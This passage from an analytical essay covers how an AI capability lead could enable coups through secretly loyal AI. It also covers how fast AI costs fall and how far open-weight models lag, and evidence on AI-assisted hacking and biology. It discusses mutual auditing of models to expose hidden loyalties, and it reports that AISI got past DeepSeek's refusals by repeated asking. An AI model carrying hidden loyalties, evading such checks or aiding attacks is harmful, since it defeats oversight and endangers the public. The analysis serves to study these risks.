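| The public | 9 months | 8 | Outmanoeuvre political opponents |

B's executives have the same leads over their own employees, the auditors and the public.

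Giving the auditors the newest model would not remove the whole gap. Forethought notes that capability can remain concentrated if only a few people have enough computing power to get the best results from a shared model. Auditors may also need the training data and code to find a carefully hidden loyalty.

A rival with equally capable AI can help guard against secret loyalties in a company's models. Davidson suggests that two companies could build their models independently and use them to check each other's. An army could also let one company's AI control a robot and give the other's the power to shut it down. Somebody would have to set up these arrangements, and they would fail if the companies colluded. But if one company is far ahead, overseers can't get an equally good system to check its AI.

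### How level and lead combine

A lead therefore still matters after AI becomes good enough to replace people, and it also makes loyal AI easier to introduce. Davidson told AXRP that a head of state with exclusive access would most obviously use it to get political and technical advice on putting loyal systems into the army and the government. Davidson thinks it is much less clear whether exclusive access would be enough for a coup without such systems, and that this may depend on whether AI could quickly design and build powerful weapons.

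But even a large lead gives little power until the AI is good enough at the relevant tasks, as in the earlier example of the chatbot company. The table below combines the two conditions. In it, "lead" means a lead over anyone who could resist or expose an attempt to take power, such as soldiers, auditors and rival companies.

| | Small lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|
| **AI cannot replace soldiers and officials** | Anyone seeking power still needs many human supporters. | The leader may get richer and receive better advice, but still needs people to use force and govern. |
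| **AI can replace soldiers and officials** | Someone who already controls an army or a government can fill it with loyal AI. Secret loyalties are possible, but others have a better chance of finding them. | A group without any official position may also be able to hack an automated army, build weapons in secret or hide loyalties that nobody else can detect. |

The table's rows are less distinct than they look, because AI may learn different jobs at different times. If it became superhuman at persuasion and political strategy before it could replace soldiers, a large lead might help someone win elections and then dismantle the checks on their power. But a large lead in hacking would not give anyone an army until there were autonomous weapons to take over.

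Cheaper AI can move a country from the top row of the table to the bottom one even if its own developers make no progress, because its government can buy what others have built. A breakthrough that one company keeps secret can move a country from the left column to the right one, even if the price of existing systems stays the same.

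## How fast costs are falling and how far behind the followers are

According to the thesis, a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper, but the leader still stays ahead. Both claims can be checked against data. The evidence on prices is better for running models than for training them.

### The price of running a model

Companies usually charge for access to a model by the token. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the benchmark. It took older models' scores on six benchmarks as thresholds, found the cheapest model that reached each one at each date, and fitted a trend to the prices. For example, GPT-4 scored 33% on the science test GPQA Diamond in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% at $0.12.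 According to the fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year.

Those rates are now mostly of historical interest, because price per token is a poor guide to the price of an answer once models reason at length. A model with cheap tokens may need many more of them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. They estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and October 2025. Their estimate for software engineering was similar, but they had so few models that the data were also compatible with no decline.

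Prices can fall without any technical progress if sellers accept lower profits. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation with only open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to these, so competition should keep prices close to cost. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found a remaining decline of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

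The rate of decline varies widely around the average. The cost of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest range. If dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, much of the fall in their cost will probably come soon after they first appear.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates a similar decline in cost, very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold at an annual rate. The article also casts doubt on Epoch AI's earlier range, which ignored reasoning models and was probably vulnerable to benchmark tuning. Even the newer estimate may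 overstate the decline for practical work, because small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published prices for individual hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. The 45-fold difference is between two companies' list prices, so it includes differences in profit margin.

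American companies also sell cheap models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model cost from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the benchmark.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on each new model, regardless of its score, stayed flat or rose, reaching thousands of dollars for some models. Developers had used the savings to build larger models that reason for longer, as the performance effect predicts.

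### The cost of training one

Developers rarely publish what they spend on training, so the evidence here is thinner. The most useful figures are outside estimates of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and gives it 126 points on its capability index. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored somewhat higher, at 133, with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth as many.

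This is a 2.8-fold saving per year, the rate the earlier examples assumed for algorithms. It is probably an underestimate for this pair, because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model. The cost in money must have fallen faster, since chips also improved. But one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rate, and another pair, discussed below, gives a far higher one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

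In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score on its index after the first closed model did. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the average gap in points was 7. Individual cases differed widely. DeepSeek-V2 roughly matched GPT-4 but came out 14 months later, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

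The May 2026 update used a slightly different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than it. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged 8 points.

These two figures look inconsistent, because at the frontier's trend of 14 points a year, 8 points should take about seven months. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI defines catching up. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

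For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. If catching up requires a higher score, Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro and was five months behind. If it beat Gemini 3 Pro in just 5% of the resamples and we counted that as catching up, we would measure the lag from the next record, in December, and get about four months.

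When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The frontier had also been rising faster than its long-run trend. It gained 11.7 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and at that rate, 8 points take just under six months. Six months is therefore the better estimate of how far behind these models were, though the scores are uncertain enough that the lag could plausibly have been four.

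### Tests that developers cannot prepare for

Lags are usually longer on tests whose questions are secret. In April 2026 CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks that it had chosen in advance, two of them with questions that are not public. It combined the results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

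*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting all the results together, on a scale where 200 extra points of ability triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

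By this measure, DeepSeek's model was about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it matched models that were only two months old.

The gap depended heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, against 91% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public tests, but part of the contrast would appear without tuning, because models that score around 90% have little room to differ. A mistake in CAISI's set-up is a less likely explanation, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond result.

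CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek's model. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

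Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that models from different periods shouldn't all be judged by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Followers can seem to have caught up with the leader on an old test only because the test has become so easy that they all do well on it.

### Hacking ability

Among dangerous capabilities, researchers have measured the lag most often for cyber capabilities. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also simulated an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from nearly seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

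The longer lag on the network attack may mean that open-weight models are worse at sustained work. AISI treats this lag as weaker evidence because it had few such simulations and could not tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it planned poorly.

Results for later models show that catching up can be uneven. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The best models ran code of their own choosing through 20 of these flaws on average, and Kimi K3 through none.

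Two months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks on its own. The researchers work at Anthropic, which had announced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, five months before the article. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warnings about a competitor's free model, but other tests also put GLM-5.3 close to the frontier. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

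There was no lag on that one test. But in October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that, on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability, GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The index is a better guide to general hacking ability, but an attacker who only needs to find known flaws may not have to wait for open models to catch up.

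### Chinese developers and home computers

Chinese developers and open-weight models lag by nearly the same amount, because the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index has been Chinese since early 2025. CAISI puts the usual gap between the best American and best Chinese models at about eight months. The Chinese and open-weight categories do not match exactly, because Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed and OpenAI has released open-weight models.

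A person with only a home computer is further behind, since the largest open-weight models need dozens of specialised chips. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. More recent scores suggest this is still roughly true. In April 2026 a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which fits on a high-end gaming card if compressed, scored 145 on Epoch AI's index. Closed models had passed that score a year earlier.

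### From months to ratios

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If followers move along the same path as leaders, then

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag / doubling time).

The table compares this rate with the seven-month doubling time that Fogelson and colleagues used in their example.

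| Lag | Ratio if task length doubles every 7 months | Ratio if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |

METR found that the best public models could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, or more than three ordinary working days. A follower four months behind would manage tasks of about 12 hours, or one long working day, and one seven months behind would manage about 7 hours.

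The gap in points gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was 5 points per doubling of task length, so a gap of 8 points would mean a ratio of about 3. That fits a six-month lag well and a four-month lag poorly. The true ratio may be higher if open-weight models do worse on long tasks, as the results from AISI's network attack suggest.

### What the public figures miss

All these lags leave out the stronger models that leading companies have not released. CAISI had a rare chance to measure the difference this makes when it tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected organisations. On a test of developing attacks from known flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. GLM-5.2 was therefore 20 percentage points behind GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, and 36 behind Mythos Preview.

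The difference may have grown since. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, but did not say how many months ahead they were. If they were three months ahead, a follower six months behind the public models would be nine months behind the internal ones. With task lengths doubling every 3.6 months, the follower's disadvantage in task length would be a factor of 5.7 rather than 3.2.

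Followers can also withhold models from the public. According to Axios, Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Comparing public download dates would therefore overstate how far behind Z.ai itself was.

The public figures also don't measure how much AI each side can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Even if both countries had equally good models, American companies together could run about seven times as many copies as Chinese companies.

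Extra computing power can also make up for a weaker model when it is easy to check whether an attempt worked. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models did in six or seven. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But a leader has both the better model and more computing power for repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month. A developer with few chips could not match that even with the same model.

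### Why the lags are so short

The earlier worked example predicted much longer lags. In it, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget was 3.4 years behind, and one with a tenth would have been 20 months behind. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, yet its GLM-5.2 came six months after the closed model it matched.

Part of the answer is that followers' budgets grow as well, whereas the example held the follower's constant. If its spending grows as fast as the leader's, its effective compute grows 14-fold a year instead of 3.92-fold, and it reaches the leader's old level much sooner. For a leader that always spends *r* times as much, the lag in years is

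ln *r* / ln 14.

A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then be 10 months behind, and one with a hundredth would be 21 months behind. The sevenfold difference in computing power between the United States and China would give a lag of 9 months, close to CAISI's estimate of 8. The match may be partly luck, because a country's share of the world's chips is only a rough guide to what its best developer spends on a model.

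Growing budgets cannot explain everything, however, because some followers reached the same score with far less compute. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and DeepSeek's updated R1, from May 2025, the same score of 142. It estimates that training Claude took 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations and training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴, about an eighth as many. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, a reduction of that size should take two years, but R1 came out three months after Claude.

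Distillation, copied methods and DeepSeek's own efficient methods could each account for some of this saving. Mertens and colleagues found differences between developers equivalent to up to 61 times as much compute, so an eightfold difference would not be unusual. R1's score may also overstate its ability if DeepSeek tuned it more closely to public tests.

More compute also improves scores less reliably than the worked example assumes. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times the compute of GPT-5 but scored almost 3 points lower. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative, but they suggest that a leader can waste a large advantage in chips. That gives followers an opportunity that a model based only on budgets would leave out.

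How much of the catching up comes from distillation also determines how far a leader could lengthen these lags by withholding its best models.

### Whether the lead is growing

The table applies the stricter rule to Epoch AI's scores. Each row is a model that set a record among open-weight models. The lag is how much earlier a closed model first scored higher.

| Open-weight model | Release | Points behind the best closed model | Lag at release |
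|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3 | 1 month |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 3 | 3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 7 | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 10 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5 | 4 months |

The followers fell further behind after R1, then closed about half of the added gap with a single release. These dates are also the most favourable to the followers, because the lag grows every day until the next open-weight model appears. Scores are uncertain by about plus or minus 2 points, so small changes from row to row mean little.

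Other measurements of the lag moved in different directions. Epoch AI's average lag estimate rose from 3.5 months to 4, which is well within the margin of error. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. The frontier has moved quickly since the last row of the table. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, 17 points above Kimi K3's score in July. Open-weight models would have had to gain about 12 points in those four months to keep the gap at 5.

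The leading American companies, by contrast, are very close. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's best model scored 166 in September 2026 and Anthropic's scored 164, a gap of less than two months at the trend rate. Anthropic was ahead in software engineering and OpenAI in mathematics. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google had a model at 166 by late October.

The leader's advantage over open-weight and Chinese developers, measured in months, has fluctuated since early 2025 with no clear trend. Measured by the length of task each side can complete, it has probably grown, because a six-month lead now means completing tasks about three times as long as the followers can, up from about twice as long. Over the same period, the price of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. So costs can fall quickly without the leader losing its advantage, at least while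 the leader keeps increasing its spending. We can't tell from these data what would happen if it stopped doing so, because the supply of computing power grew throughout the period. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

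## What the evidence shows about cheap capability and misuse

By 2026 open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If cost alone determines the amount of misuse, attacks should rise as each capability gets cheap, whoever the target is. If misuse depends on how attackers' capabilities compare with defenders', attacks should rise mainly against organisations whose defences have fallen behind. Computer security is the best place to test these predictions because attacks are frequent and because, in April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders a new capability months before attackers could download anything like it.

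### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not put its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme that gave selected defenders access in the meantime. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorgan Chase, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also had access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

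Within weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine. Maintainers had patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

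Most other repairs took longer. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects by 22 May. By Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the data suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

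Part of the delay was normal, since the programme was only six weeks old. Anthropic follows an industry convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch, so that users can update before attackers exploit it. But outsiders still can't tell from the public record how quickly the flaws were fixed. After five months, the security company VulnCheck found many discrepancies in Anthropic's ledger of flaws, which had received only two bulk updates and so gave misleading dates.

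Firefox is a more encouraging case. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic model found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. In a single version, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. It fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April. Mozilla already had systems for testing reports, removing duplicates and shipping patches, all of which a small volunteer project may lack.

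Pesoli and colleagues give a simple formula for what it costs to find one genuine flaw:

cost per flaw = (*G* + *V*) / (*N* × *π*),

where *G* is the cost of generating *N* reports with a model, *V* is the cost of checking them, and *π* is the share that turn out to be genuine. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $10,000, and an expert who costs $100 an hour spends two hours on each. If 10% are genuine, each flaw costs $2,100. Making the model ten times cheaper reduces this only to $2,010, while a more accurate model whose reports are genuine half the time reduces it to $420. Someone then has to write, review and release the patches. Cheap models can therefore bury a project in reports without making its software much safer.

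An attacker avoids some of this work by trying each suspected flaw on a target, and has no patches to release. If models become cheaper to run, attackers may therefore benefit more than the people who maintain the software, at least if the attackers don't mind being noticed.

### How large the advance was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. Most of them test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released around the same time, was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had found the two models nearly equal, partly because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

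AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found the largest improvement in carrying out attacks. Performance continued to improve on short hacking exercises and rose significantly on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Recorded serious flaws among 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for far more searching than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage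 in discovery was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

If so, attackers could still find flaws with other models, and withholding this one mainly denied them a much better way to turn flaws into working attacks. That still helped defenders, because organisations often leave known flaws unpatched for months.

This adaptation buffer began to close in stages. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking, and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The arrival of comparable open-weight models mattered more for attackers.

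| 2026 | Defenders | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| April | Selected organisations get Mythos Preview | None comparable |
| June | Customers get Claude Fable 5, with safeguards | GLM-5.2 matches closed models from November to February |
| July | No change in access | Kimi K3 fails to build a complete attack from any of 41 browser flaws |
| September | No change in access | GLM-5.3 builds complete attacks on its own |
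| October | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access, including to Mythos 5.1 | GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on a broad index |

Defenders with access therefore had about five months before an open-weight model could do something similar. Judging by the broad index Barry reported, GLM-5.3 was at best level with Mythos Preview and probably a little behind it. Safeguards in the open-weight models were little obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused to help, but AISI got round this by asking a few more times. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

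### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). They attributed it to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model plan and carry out an attack with little human help. Security teams originally wrote such programs to test their own networks. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that attackers were combining them with cheap open models, or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of their systems.

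The most prominent framework was Artex. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), it was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The frameworks work faster than people, search a target exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run. But the NCSC stressed that they exploited old weaknesses and gave a typical attacker no new capability.

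An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that dozens of groups were delegating decisions to AI, and that older models such as DeepSeek's worked well enough for many of them. In one case, an attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database, a type of weakness programmers have known about for decades.

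On AISI's simulated network attack, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 10,000 runs would cost $850,000 with Claude and $11,900 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network. The simulation also gave the models initial access and had no active defenders. An attacker with 10,000 possible targets may still prefer the cheaper model, because some of the targets will be badly protected.

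This evidence doesn't prove that cheaper AI caused more harm overall. Some attackers may have used AI for break-ins they would otherwise have carried out by hand. Victims may have become more likely to recognise AI-assisted attacks after months of warnings. Many of the models were old, so a sudden fall in their price can't explain why the rise began in September. The spread of easy-to-use frameworks fits the timing better.

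Three weeks before the November report, the NCSC's annual review was more cautious. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and Linux developers had patched over a thousand in a month, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the November report if AI-assisted attacks were rising from a low level while total exploitation had grown much less than the number of known flaws.

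Attackers can also break in without exploiting software flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 review of breaches, in which attackers got in through a software flaw in 20% of cases and by abusing login details in 22%. Attackers choose the easiest route, so making flaws easier to find does not increase break-ins proportionally.

Most importantly, the NCSC judged that organisations could have prevented nearly everything it had seen by following good security practice. This is strong evidence that cheap AI had not made defence hopeless, but weaker evidence that defenders will keep up. Many organisations have accumulated outdated equipment for decades, and US officials were dealing with outages that hurried patching seemed to have partly caused. One of the November report's authors had warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous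 defences were not yet reliable.

The judgement may not hold for long. On 1 December the NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its title suggests a change in what attackers can do as well as in how cheaply they can do it. Outside government, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a run of critical flaws that people had started to call "Black October". He thought the strain on emergency responders was a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to repair the internet, but he expected the wave of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

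### Biology in tests and in the laboratory

Researchers can't count biological attacks and look for a trend, so they rely on tests of models and trials with people. On some tests, open-weight models barely lagged behind closed ones. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a test that OpenAI ran before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The questions covered troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that biologists usually pick up in the lab. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of human experts' estimated score.

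In 2025, a novice could download a model that answered such questions well. A randomised trial from that summer suggests that good answers were not enough to make someone dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that stood in for work with viruses. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the whole series, compared with about 7% of the others.

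The difference is not statistically significant and comes from only nine people who finished. The trial therefore could not rule out that AI helps a little, or even doubles a small chance of success. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also now well over a year old, and people have had more practice using them.

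The gap between the test and the trial has several likely causes. A test question describes the problem accurately, whereas a novice may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may describe it badly. The novice also has to carry out the advice by hand. In computer security, a model can run commands itself, read any error message and try again within seconds. A biological experiment may take days to fail, and the model receives only what the person reports.

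A would-be attacker needs more than advice. Zhang proposes describing potential attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. If a project has five stages and a group has a 50% chance of completing each, its overall chance of success is about 3%. If AI raises the chance to 90% at the two stages that depend most on knowledge, the overall chance rises to 10%. If the group can't obtain the necessary materials, its overall chance is zero however good the advice is.

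The danger a model poses can therefore depend on who uses it. A state programme may already have trained staff and equipment, and lack only the answers to a few hard questions. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it could not confidently rule out, from its tests, that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang quotes the machine learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

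An attacker needs to buy or learn other things besides the model to reach a dangerous level of capability. When the model accounts for little of the money and time required, making it cheaper hardly changes who can carry out an attack. A better model could change this much more if it replaced skills that now take years to learn.

### Threshold or race

Attackers seem to have gone after so many organisations in the autumn attacks because it had suddenly become cheap to search everywhere for weaknesses that had existed for years. The thesis predicts this for targets whose defences do not improve. But defence seems to explain which organisations suffered, since the same cheap models apparently achieved little against those that followed good practice. The thesis on its own does not predict that.

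The NCSC's evidence is biased towards the race view, though, because the agency learns of attacks only when someone notices them, and the current frameworks are easy to notice. A careful attacker who used a better model to get into a well-defended network might not appear in the data. The agency warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

A better test would be to follow organisations after they have repaired their systems. If harm depends on whether attackers' capability passes a fixed threshold, attacks should keep succeeding at the higher rate for as long as capable models stay cheap. If it depends on attackers' capability relative to defenders', successful attacks should fall at the organisations that caught up and stay high at those that did not. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, expects something like the second outcome. He compares the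 coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth that makes fires dangerous.

Researchers could make a sharper comparison using flaws that Mythos Preview found through Project Glasswing and that maintainers patched before September. They could compare organisations that installed the patches promptly with similar ones that did not. If GLM-5.3 and its successors led to many more break-ins only in the second group, the five-month buffer was useful and the slow organisations wasted it. If break-ins rose equally in both groups, attackers were finding other flaws faster than anyone could repair them.

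We can't make such a comparison in biology, because the attacks people fear most are so rare. If cheap AI tripled the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 3%, a year without one would still be 97% likely, compared with 99% before, so we would learn almost nothing from a quiet year. We would learn more by repeating the laboratory trial with each new generation of models. If novices' success stayed low for several generations and then rose sharply, that would be good evidence of a threshold. Separate tests could then show whether controls on materials and equipment would still stop most people who had crossed it.

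## How large a lead brings control or monopoly

Open-weight and Chinese developers are roughly four to eight months behind the leading American companies, whose models can therefore complete tasks a few times as long. Whether such a lead is enough to take over a government or a market depends on how much an advantage in AI capability changes the outcome.

### From strength to a chance of winning

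Economists describe contests with formulas that convert each side's strength into its chance of winning, or into its share if the sides divide the prize. The best-known formula comes from Gordon Tullock, who studied how interest groups compete for government favours. If the two sides have strengths *A* and *B*, the first wins with probability

*p* = *A*ᵐ / (*A*ᵐ + *B*ᵐ).

The exponent *m* determines how much an advantage in strength raises the chance of winning. If *m* is 1, a leader with twice its rival's strength wins 67% of the time, because the weights in the formula are 2 to 1. If *m* is 5, the weights are 32 to 1 and the leader wins 97% of the time. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) interprets the exponent as a measure of noise. When it is close to zero, both sides have nearly equal chances whatever their strengths. When it is very high, the stronger side almost always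 wins, even if only slightly stronger.

The table shows how large a lead is needed for a 95% chance of winning. The last column converts the lead to months, assuming that strength is proportional to the length of task an AI system can complete and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

| Exponent | Chance of winning with twice the strength | Strength ratio needed for a 95% chance | Lag that gives this ratio |
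|---|---|---|---|
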